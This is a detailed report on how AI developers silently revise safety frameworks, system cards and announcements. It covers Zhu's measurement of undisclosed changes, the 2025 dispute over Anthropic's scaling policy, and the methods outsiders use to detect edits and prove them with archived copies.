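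Anthropic announced the changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the earlier versions are no longer available. The document's changelog lists version 1 (19 December 2025), version 1.1 (2 March 2026), version 1.2 (8 June 2026) and version 2 (24 July 2026). When Zhu collected the documents, only version 2 was on the portal that hosts them. He could not retrieve the other three, although he had found fourteen other files in the Internet Archive. He treats the withdrawal of earlier versions as a separate pattern from silent editing.

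The missing texts matter because most of the listed changes concern thresholds. In version 1.1, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of its risk categories. In version 1.2, it revised the threshold for help with producing novel chemical or biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". A reader cannot tell from this whether Anthropic made the threshold easier or harder to cross. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in version 1.2 and again six weeks later in version 2, so the wording that applied during those six weeks is missing too.

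Many organisations show only the current edition of a compliance document so that nobody follows an old one by mistake, and Anthropic may simply have done the same. A lab might also have good reason to withdraw a text quietly if it contained hazardous detail, since an announcement would prompt people to look for the old copy. That seems unlikely here, because the changelog describes risk tiers and terminology, and Anthropic also publishes capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic still provided older versions of that policy when Zhu collected them, and he found marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, so the company evidently doesn't object in general to leaving old safety documents online. It could restore the three missing texts so that readers could check the changelog against them.

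### Links that come and go

Some changes look suspicious only because a monitoring service reports them out of context. On 27 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' web pages, recorded a new link on OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 system card to a post about the security incident at Hugging Face. By 7 September, it had recorded that three other links had replaced that one. Two days later, it logged three more replacements and the removal of a title line.

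OpenAI similarly removed the link to the incident post from its GPT-5.5 page and added one to a safety overview of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ConductAtlas said this shifted emphasis away from specific past incidents and towards newer documents.

OpenAI's website probably fills the list of links on the GPT-5 page automatically, so the disappearance of the link to the incident post doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding an embarrassing episode. The list sits under the heading "Keep reading", and the link appeared there the day after the post was published and disappeared as newer posts came out. ConductAtlas rated the GPT-5 changes as low in severity and found the wording about biological harm unchanged.

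The log's text for that page is only about fourteen sentences long, so the log appears to cover the introductory page and not the full card. If OpenAI deleted a sentence from the PDF, as it did with GPT-4.5, the log would probably not show it.

### Silent edits to research posts

The firmest evidence of a silent edit is a pair of dated copies with different wording. Zhu's catalogue has such pairs for frameworks but doesn't cover research posts, and none has come to light for a research post. The closest cases are OpenAI's *Hello World* and the opening of the sentence about attack speed on Anthropic's espionage page. In both, the old wording is known only from a reader's quotation.

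This is weak evidence of how often labs edit their posts. To prove an edit, someone has to compare a copy of the page saved before the change with one saved after it. The earlier copy is easy to miss. In six of Zhu's nine cases, the changed copy dates from within three weeks of the version's publication, so an archive that first saved the page a month after publication would have only the new text.

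In all nine cases, at least one of the two copies came from the Internet Archive. Researchers also had a reason to collect frameworks, which are few and commit companies to specific actions. Journalists and AI researchers were reading the GPT-4.5 card on launch day. A note about a training method attracts far fewer readers, and hardly any of them will save a copy in case the wording changes.

Labs may also have less reason to edit research posts quietly, since a preliminary finding doesn't commit them to anything. If their edits resemble those in Zhu's catalogue, most will fix spelling and links. But a lab can change a number in a results table as easily as it can correct a surname, and the changed number is much harder to spot without the earlier copy.

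## How much of a revision do labs' own accounts disclose?

The main measurement so far comes from *Silent Revision*, Zhu's September 2026 study, which also catalogued re-uploads under unchanged labels. It covers only safety frameworks. Zhu excluded system cards because each describes a model at a single moment, and he did not examine research posts. His figures therefore measure how fully companies describe changes to their standing commitments, not how often labs alter research findings.

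### What Zhu counted

Seven of the twelve developers in the study had published at least two labelled versions of a framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. These versions form nineteen consecutive pairs, of which Zhu traced twelve. He left out Anthropic's revision from 2.0 to 2.1, Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0, and five pairs for which Anthropic had published a redline.

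Zhu counted commitments, which he defined as statements that the company will, aims to or may do something, or already does it as standing practice. For each pair of versions, he looked for each of the older version's commitments in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. He then searched the newer version for commitments with no counterpart in the older one. This gave 710 entries, with some long-lived commitments appearing once for each revision they went through.

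A change is material in this study if it alters any of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "aim to" is material, and so is replacing "aim to" with "may". Deleting an item from a list is also material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example".

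Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision (a changelog, version table, announcement or redline). He asked whether someone who read only that account would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction.

If so, the change is *announced*. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, and stated this in item 11 of its changelog. The code also applies to an account that names an identifiable group of commitments and gives the direction they changed, so a company doesn't have to list every change to get full credit.

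A change is *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would know the timetable had changed, but not that Microsoft had doubled the maximum gap.

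Labs do not disclose the remaining changes in their own accounts of the revisions. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The next version of the document kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change.

Zhu calculates two versions of the silent revision rate from these codes:

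strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the beta version of its framework with version 2. Zhu coded 18 as announced, 14 as partially announced (mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed) and 10 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 24/42 = 0.57. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 10/42 = 0.24.

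### What companies left out

Labs gave an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. In the table, an itemised account lists individual changes, and a narrative account is prose, usually an announcement.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
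| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
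| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Overall, the strict rate is 64% (95% interval 59 to 69%) and the lenient rate is 30% (26 to 35%). The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 392 changes as independent even though changes in the same revision depend on the same changelog.

These rates exclude the four xAI pairs because xAI published no account of any of them. Those pairs contain another 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

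The strict rate was 70% for narrative accounts and 61% for itemised ones. Zhu tested the difference by going through all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narrative, and about one in eight produced a gap at least as large. The data therefore don't show that itemised accounts disclose more than narrative ones.

Length didn't reduce silence much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and has a strict silence rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and the lowest rate in the table. Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to have less silence (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But the correlation weakens to −0.13 when he divides the number of items by the number of material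 changes. Detailed lists may plausibly reduce silence, but eight revisions are too few to establish that.

Redlines disclose more because they mark every change to the text, so Zhu assigns revisions published with one a rate of zero. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of its eight revisions (Zhu's text says seven, but his table lists eight). Zhu checked the zero rate on one of the five, the April 2026 revision from 3.0 to 3.1.

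Anthropic's version-history page described that revision as two minor clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found five material changes, four of them weakenings. The redline marked all five, but under the strict reading, Anthropic's prose accounts did not disclose two of them. One concerned how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which assess the risks of its models. The changelog mentioned this topic but not the direction of the change. The other changed the comparison used to decide when a Risk Report must cover a model in internal use, and neither prose account mentioned it.

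This redline marks fifteen passages but doesn't separate the six purely editorial ones from the nine that produce the material changes. It also doesn't indicate whether a new wording is stricter or looser, so readers have to work out both for themselves.

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026, when a California law requiring developers to justify material changes to their frameworks took effect. The strict rate was 60% in the three earlier revisions (92 of 153 changes) and 67% in the five later ones (160 of 239). The comparison shows only that the share of undisclosed changes did not visibly drop once the law was in force. It is not evidence that the law made companies less open, because the groups are tiny and contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56%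 to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

### Do weakenings get less notice?

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, and in 230 of them (75%) the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. He counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

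Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and also concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because Zhu took some of the examples that anchored his coding from theirs.

More troublingly, companies seem less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) and 62% of new commitments.

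Under the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings, so companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings. But among the changes they did mention, they were more likely to name the topic without the direction when the change was a weakening. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 it deleted the figure and the dates and wrote "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

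Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap between the shares of weakenings (70%) and strengthenings (52%) that were silent. All 23 weakenings in its two revisions were silent under the strict reading, but only 6 of its 17 strengthenings were. Without Google DeepMind, the counts in Zhu's table give 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Still, weakenings were silent at a higher rate than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which would be fairly unlikely if both kinds of change were equally likely to be silent. However, four of the eight revisions had four or fewer strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the gap was only two percentage points. The pattern is probably real, though the evidence for it is weaker than the overall percentages suggest.

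Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that nobody in a large organisation sees everything it changes, so changelog writers record the changes they intended and miss the rest. That would explain why changelogs omit changes, but not why they are more likely to omit those that weaken commitments. The second is that organisations display their formal commitments to outsiders and say less about loosening them. Zhu thinks his results fit the second explanation better, but he doesn't infer intent. Changelog writers may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

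### How reliable are the figures?

Zhu coded the changes with help from a Claude model on the first pass through all 710 entries, and no other human coded them independently. He then reviewed 244 entries one by one and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one change. He also had the model recode all the entries three times without access to the earlier codes. The new codes differed from his often enough that he went back over 249 entries, had fresh copies of the model code those entries blind, and reviewed the disagreements again.

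The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu recoded the changes, mostly because Zhu moved some from silent to partially announced. The strict rate counts both codes as silence, so it only fell from 67% to 64%. Zhu used the same codebook in both rounds, so the large drop is a reason to be cautious about quoting the lenient rate.

The strict rate has its own weakness, because it depends on the line between announced and partially announced. Zhu had two other Claude models code fifty entries and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their codes closely matched his on which changes were material (0.94 and 1.00). On whether a change had been announced, agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that the measure's inventor sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about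 partial announcements. Still, the models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% on that sample, against 58% with Zhu's, so the rate didn't depend much on the coder.

Using coders from outside the Claude family would have helped. Models from one developer may misread a passage in the same way, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. There is no sign that Anthropic benefited, since its two revisions are in the middle of the range, but the reliability checks could not have detected a bias that all the coders shared.

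One of Zhu's main examples shows how much judgement the coding involves. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures failed to keep up with its models. Zhu codes this commitment as silently weakened in version 2.0, where Anthropic says in the matching passage that it will act "promptly to reduce interim risk". But Anthropic also promises, in the same section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to pause training of comparably capable models until the required security is in place. Another coder might reasonably have recorded a smaller change.

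The rate of silent changes also depends on whether they are counted by promise or by section. If a company loosens three promises in one section and mentions none of them, that is three silent changes by the first count but only one by the second. Zhu recalculated the rates by section, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, and got a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. These are lower than the rates by promise and closer to the experience of someone who reads the whole document, while the rates by promise suit a reader who relies on a particular promise.

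Neither method weights changes by importance. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a narrower one that applies only while it has a significant lead. It explained this at length, so the change counts as announced. It did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list had one entry at the time, for cyber operations. Each change counts once, although most readers would care more about the pause. A company could therefore score badly despite being frank about its biggest decision, or score well by listing minor changes and leaving out a crucial one.

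Zhu's measure also doesn't count explanations by outsiders. After the rewrite, the research organisation GovAI published *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a guide to how the new policy works and what changed. Readers who found it were better informed than the rate implies, but the guide doesn't make Anthropic's own account more complete.

No one has applied the same method to bank policies, privacy notices or engineering standards, so it is unclear whether a strict rate of 64% is unusually high. The changelogs for those documents may be just as incomplete.

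### The May 2025 dispute over Anthropic's policy

Zhu's method treats everything a company publishes about a revision as one account, but a dispute in May 2025 showed that a change's place in that account can matter a lot.

Anthropic's policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher levels for more dangerous models. In 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy still didn't define ASL-4 and that the version-history page didn't mention that the promise had been removed.

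Anthropic replied that the policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Version 2.2 does have a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, but the policy left the description of those safeguards to a future update. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to the next level, and that these were still missing.

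Obsolete later added a note to its article saying that a redline linked from the version-history page did discuss the change. The changelog at the back of the policy also discusses it. Under 31 March 2025, Anthropic writes that it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment because its thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. A reader pointed out this entry in a comment under the article. The version-history page lists no redline for the March revision, so Obsolete probably meant the May redline, which has the same changelog at the back.

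By Zhu's rules, Anthropic announced the change, though he did not trace this revision, so it isn't in his figures. But on the version-history page, Anthropic mentioned only its new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Someone who read only that page would not have known that this replaced an earlier commitment. The notice had been public for seven weeks, but it was clearly easy to overlook, since a journalist who was looking for this change missed it at first.

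The other complaint was about security. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Among insiders, the October 2024 version exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion of that revision. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. In a comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the article's author called this a more significant retreat than the one over ASL-4.

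Anthropic disclosed this change in the changelog, in a redline and on the version-history page, where it called the change "a minor revision". How minor it was depends on who counts as a "sophisticated" insider. The policy's new footnote defines the term as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The changelog entry omits this definition, so its readers would know that Anthropic had narrowed the requirement but could easily underestimate by how much, because "sophisticated" suggests a trained spy. In the entry, Anthropic argued that relatively few employees might be capable of theft, but gave no number.

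Critics doubted that the group was small, since many technical staff may need such access. They also noted that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that exempts these employees may give less protection against outsiders too. The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had been unable to meet its earlier requirement. The change could have an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Anthropic's report on the release, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says the company had begun preparing for ASL-3 before it knew that an upcoming model would need it. The question remains open because outsiders couldn't see which safeguards were in place on 13 May.

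Anthropic's defenders reasonably replied that a company writing a policy years ahead will get some things wrong, and that it often understands a risk best shortly before it has to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists regular revision among the features these policies share. One participant in the October 2024 discussion first criticised Anthropic for dropping specific security measures, then changed their mind because committing early to particular measures could waste resources on the wrong ones. Anthropic attributed its 2026 rewrite of the policy to experience, judging in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some parts of the original plan had worked as hoped and others had not. A personal post from inside the company, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, although people could easily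 think it was binding itself.

This is a good argument for letting companies change their policies, but it has little bearing on how they should announce the changes. A company that has learned a requirement is unnecessary can say so prominently and explain what it learned. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the change reflects better judgement or convenience. A few days' notice also gives them little chance to object before the new rule applies. One defender of flexible policies suggested a short public comment period, which seems a modest request when a change affects an imminent release, although a company facing an urgent problem might need an exception.

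In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. Taken literally, that required something like a redline, but Anthropic didn't publish one for version 3.0. It could have listed the commitments it was dropping, even if a redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 didn't mention even the topic of 27 of the 86 material changes. Since then, Anthropic has published a redline with every revision and promised to log all changes on the web page and in the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has changelog entries going back to 2023.

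### What would a count for research posts need?

Zhu could start from labelled versions, but research posts rarely have them. A researcher would have to list the posts and compare whatever dated copies exist, and would miss any edit that the lab made and reversed between copies.

The unit of analysis would also have to change, because most research posts report findings rather than commitments. A material change might be a different number in a table, a different description of the method, a new or missing caveat, or a more confident conclusion. "Weakened" would also need a new meaning, because research becomes more accurate when a lab tones down a claim that went beyond its evidence.

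The researcher would then need to decide what counts as telling the reader about a change. Zhu ignores statements that employees make in a personal capacity. Under that rule, OpenAI's edit to *Hello World* would probably count as silent, because a researcher disclosed it only on a forum. Anthropic's espionage page would be a mixed case, since its edit note may list only one of two changes to the same sentence.

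Most posts may never change materially, so a study of disclosure would have to report both how many posts changed and how many of those changes the labs disclosed. It would also need a random sample, because famous posts attract more scrutiny and perhaps more careful corrections. The sample would have to be large. If 5% of posts had one material change each, 400 posts would yield only 20 changes. If half of those were undisclosed, the 95% confidence interval for the undisclosed share would run from about 30% to 70%.

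At least two people should code the changes independently and, where possible, without knowing which lab wrote each post. They should also code a matching set of preprints or journal articles. Without that comparison, even a precise figure wouldn't show whether labs are less open about their edits than other publishers of research.

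## How can an outsider detect a change and prove it?

To prove an edit, an outsider needs dated copies from before and after the change. Somebody has to make the first copy before anyone suspects an edit, so most of the procedure is for readers who haven't yet noticed a problem.

### On first reading

The first step is to save the page and, separately, every PDF it links to. Labs often keep the main document apart from the page that introduces it. OpenAI, for example, hosts the full GPT-5 system card on a different site, so a reader who saves only the short introductory page has none of the test results. When OpenAI revised its card for an earlier model, o1, one regular observer found changes in both the web page and the PDF. In the revised PDF, OpenAI acknowledged that its testers had worked on a different version of the model from the one it released.

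A screenshot is a useful extra because it preserves charts and layout, but software can't easily compare two screenshots word by word.

The copy also needs a date that doesn't come from the lab, because the lab's own date can be wrong. OpenAI's web version of the o3 and o4-mini system card says "Published March 1, 2024" at the top, although the models came out in April 2025. The reader should write down the page's address and the date, time and time zone in which the copy was made.

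The reader then computes a hash of the saved file, usually a 64-character code from a method called SHA-256. If the hash still matches later, the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. A match doesn't prove that the text came from the lab, because someone could have altered the saved page before computing the hash. To prove that the file existed by a certain date, the reader has to put the hash somewhere dated that they can't change later, such as an email to several colleagues. For each safety framework in his study, Zhu kept the original file, a plain-text version, the hash and a record of where the file came from. He released the collection under a DOI, so a lab that disputes his reading can check it against the same files.

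### What a public snapshot adds

Other people have to trust the reader who made the copy, so the next step is to request a snapshot from a public archive on the same day. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine collects pages through crawlers, programs that visit and copy websites, and also saves individual pages when visitors ask it to. Each snapshot has its own address that includes the date and time, so a lab and its critic can look at the same text.

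A snapshot is good evidence that the Archive received that text from that address at the recorded time. It doesn't show that every visitor saw that text, since a site can send different versions to different people. Two snapshots with different wording show that the text changed between them, but not exactly when, how many times or why.

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra illustrates all of this, though it is not a research post. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back with different test scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, dated the changes from the Archive's snapshots. Five snapshots from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. showed Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. A sixth, from 5:20 p.m., showed 2%, so OpenAI must have changed the figure after the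 fifth snapshot and before the sixth.

By the next evening, the rate was back at 4.2%, so someone who saved the page at 3 p.m. on launch day and checked that figure a day later would have missed two edits. The reported score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have seen a change but missed the 78%.

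The snapshots also didn't show why OpenAI had changed the scores. Some edits made Astra look better next to its rivals, while others raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of available performance. It had earlier blamed the takedown on a software bug and then on an internet outage, but now said only that it had nothing to do with the scores and would not give the reason. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that better numbers help their marketing. An engineer at Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He also wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score. Readers would have learned more from that than from extra snapshots.

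### Where the archives fail

Six snapshots in three hours reflect the attention a major launch attracts. The Archive may have no snapshot of an obscure research note, but that proves nothing about the page, because the Archive may not have visited it.

Some sites block crawlers. The operator of one automated tracker reported that OpenAI's site regularly returned error pages or CAPTCHAs, while Google, Meta and Anthropic let the tracker through. Changing the tracker's network address only sometimes helped. The Internet Archive's crawler could be blocked in the same way, so a reader who requests a snapshot should open it straight away to check that the Archive hasn't saved an error message instead of the article.

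Pages that rely on scripts in the visitor's browser to fill in their content cause a different problem. A crawler that doesn't run the scripts, or stops before they finish, saves an incomplete page. In a stored copy of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the word "Loading…" still appears above the first paragraph. This is harmless because the text below it loaded. But an interactive chart may take its numbers from a separate file that the Archive saved on another day or not at all.

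The Archive may also remove snapshots from public view at a site owner's request, so a public snapshot can't replace the reader's own copy. Documents behind a registration form are at particular risk because crawlers generally can't reach them. The three early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework that Zhu could not retrieve had been on a portal that required registration.

It is unclear how completely the Archive covers the labs' research posts. A snapshot in a second archive offers some protection, but its value as evidence depends on who runs that archive. Archive.today, a popular alternative, has an anonymous operator, so no known institution vouches for its copies, and a snapshot there is weak proof on its own.

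### Comparing two copies

To compare copies of a page, the reader extracts the plain text from each, leaving out menus and code, and runs a program that marks the differences. Comparing the raw web pages works poorly because their code can change between visits even when the wording doesn't. Extracting the text drops images, however, so the comparison won't show when a lab has redrawn a chart with new numbers.

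An outsider should extract the text of both copies with the same tool and keep the originals. ConductAtlas, a monitoring service, logged a change to OpenAI's page for its Frontier Governance Framework in July 2026 but withdrew the record on 8 October. *This record has been withdrawn* (2026) explains that a newer extraction tool found the same text in both copies. The old tool had counted material such as page titles, navigation and lists of related articles as part of the document. ConductAtlas withdrew its 27 August record of a change to the GPT-5 card on the same day, for the same reason. It could find these mistakes only because it still had the original copies.

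The last step is to separate material changes from layout changes. A new hash doesn't show which kind occurred. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for 10 September gives a new hash for the GPT-5 page, but the only difference was that the title "GPT-5 System Card | OpenAI" had returned to the top of the recorded text after dropping out the day before.

### The Hugging Face link that disappeared

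The record of the missing Hugging Face link looks more serious. On 7 September 2026, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed the link from the GPT-5 system card. It led to a post about a July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In the text that ConductAtlas compared, the link had been in the "Keep reading" list below the article. If that list shows recent posts, each link should move down and drop off as newer posts come out. The table shows the list in five successive copies of the page.

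| Copy | First link | Second link | Third link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August | **Hugging Face incident (26 August)** | Zero Data Retention (19 August) | Pacing model development (18 August) |
| 2 September | Path to Astra (1 September) | **Hugging Face incident (26 August)** | Zero Data Retention (19 August) |
| 5 September | Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Path to Astra (1 September) | **Hugging Face incident (26 August)** |
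| 7 September | An Alien Mind (6 September) | Research acceleration (6 September) | Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| 9 September | Navier–Stokes problem (8 September) | AI and teen development (8 September) | An Alien Mind (6 September) |

The newest post is always at the top of the list. The Hugging Face link moved down one place in each of the copies that ConductAtlas recorded on 2 and 5 September. Two posts published on 6 September pushed it off the list, and it was missing from the next copy. Two more posts on 8 September pushed out another two links, which ConductAtlas recorded the next day. In late July, before the Hugging Face post existed, ConductAtlas had also logged newer links replacing all three on the list.

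A reader can also check whether other pages changed at the same time. According to ConductAtlas' *Version history*, the link also disappeared from the Frontier Governance Framework page on 7 September. The history has 22 entries after the first copy, from July to September, and fifteen of them describe what changed. All fifteen concern titles, loading messages, an audio feature or links to other posts, not the framework's own text.

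The missing link was also outside the card's own text, unlike the sentence that OpenAI cut from the GPT-4.5 card.

None of this proves that software alone chooses the links. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra is also dated 3 September but isn't in any of the five copies, so the list doesn't include every new post.

### Errors in automated summaries

ConductAtlas publishes the compared text along with an automated summary, which doesn't always match the text. On 4 September, it reported that OpenAI had removed the Hugging Face link from its GPT-5.5 page, but the link was still in the new text, as the third item in a list. A stray message about video playback had disappeared from that list, so the software divided the text into sentences differently. The link moved into the previous numbered sentence, and the software marked the old sentence as removed.

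The same fault probably explains why ConductAtlas, in the history of the governance page, reports that OpenAI removed the Hugging Face link on 4 September and again on 7 September, but doesn't describe the link's return in between. In another record, ConductAtlas mistook the reading list on the GPT-5.5 page for the card's table of contents.

Long lists can also mislead. ConductAtlas's stored copy of an OpenAI page listing system cards ends with a "Load more" button. If a site adds such a button, older cards seem to disappear from the text, although visitors can still reach them with a click.

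The main danger is that someone quotes the first line of a summary without opening the comparison underneath.

### Who watches the labs?

ConductAtlas follows several hundred companies and checks most documents daily. Its *How the archive is captured and verified* describes a process much like the one above. The service opens pages built by scripts in an automated browser, saves the raw page or PDF, records the time and a SHA-256 hash, and adds a reference to a Wayback Machine snapshot where one is available. It uses Claude models to help rate the severity of each provision as high, medium or low, and warns that the models make errors.

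The ratings depend on how a provision affects users, such as which rights they give up and whether they can opt out. These criteria suit privacy policies much better than safety findings. If a lab changed a safety test result from 4% to 2%, no user would lose a right, and the scale has no obvious way to show that the change mattered.

Coverage is also uneven. In October 2026, ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* listed seventeen documents for OpenAI, eight for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind, with monitoring of the last still pending. The service has collected safety frameworks and some system cards, including a PDF copy of the GPT-4o card. But it says it covers terms of service, privacy policies, user agreements and governance documents, and doesn't mention research posts.

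The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a tracker called Watchtower. Zhu describes it as a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the project also tracks violations of those policies.

Finding a violation can require reading a whole report or questioning the company. Gallagher reports that OpenAI said in the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex safety report that it was activating the safeguards for the model's "High" cybersecurity rating. On page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. Comparing versions would not have revealed the discrepancy, because both statements were in the same report. The project also asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for an updated version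 of Gemini's Deep Think mode, which had more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. A spokesperson answered that the existing evaluations applied.

Gallagher groups the cases by whether a company evaded, ignored or changed its own rules. It is unclear how Watchtower itself grades an edit, and neither Zhu nor Gallagher mentions any coverage of research posts. Zhu used trackers to find possible versions of a framework but never relied on a tracker alone as evidence, which is sensible given the mistakes in ConductAtlas's summaries.

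Open Terms Archive checks more often. It has visited 56 sets of terms from twelve generative AI providers twice a day since November 2025. It too tracks policies and terms, not research. Such projects also may not last. Its earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, which volunteers took over from a university project, covered 48 services but stopped tracking them on 1 December 2025.

A small project outside the industry may be the best model for tracking changes to research posts. Swift (2025), in *Tracking APS AI Transparency Statements*, announced a tool that copies the AI transparency statements of Australian government agencies into version-control software, which keeps every saved version of a file with its date and shows what changed between versions. A research group that often cites lab posts could do the same for a few hundred of them, though it would catch only edits made after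 it started.

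## Will the page last, and how should it be cited?

A reader who follows a citation to a lab's post may find the text the citing author read, a revised version, a different page or an error message. Researchers have measured how often pages change or disappear, both for scholarly references and for the web in general, but we know of no such measurement for AI labs' research posts.

### How fast web references decay

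*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) examined science, technology and medicine articles published from 1997 to 2012 in arXiv, Elsevier journals and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The researchers extracted more than a million links to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs. They tried each link and searched six web archives for a snapshot made close to the date of the citing article.

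They use the term *reference rot* to cover both link rot and content drift. They found it in one in five articles overall, and in seven in ten of those that linked to ordinary web pages. The second figure is more relevant to anyone citing a lab's post, because the first includes articles with no such links.

In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) took the same 1,059,742 links and compared old and new texts, which the 2014 study had not done. For each link, they searched 19 archives for the last snapshot before the citing article came out and the first one after. If the two snapshots had nearly the same text, the researchers assumed that the article's author had seen that text. This gave them a reliable copy for only about 30% of the links. In August 2015 they compared these copies with the live pages. Of the 241,091 links that still worked, 184,065 (76%)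 led to a text that had changed.

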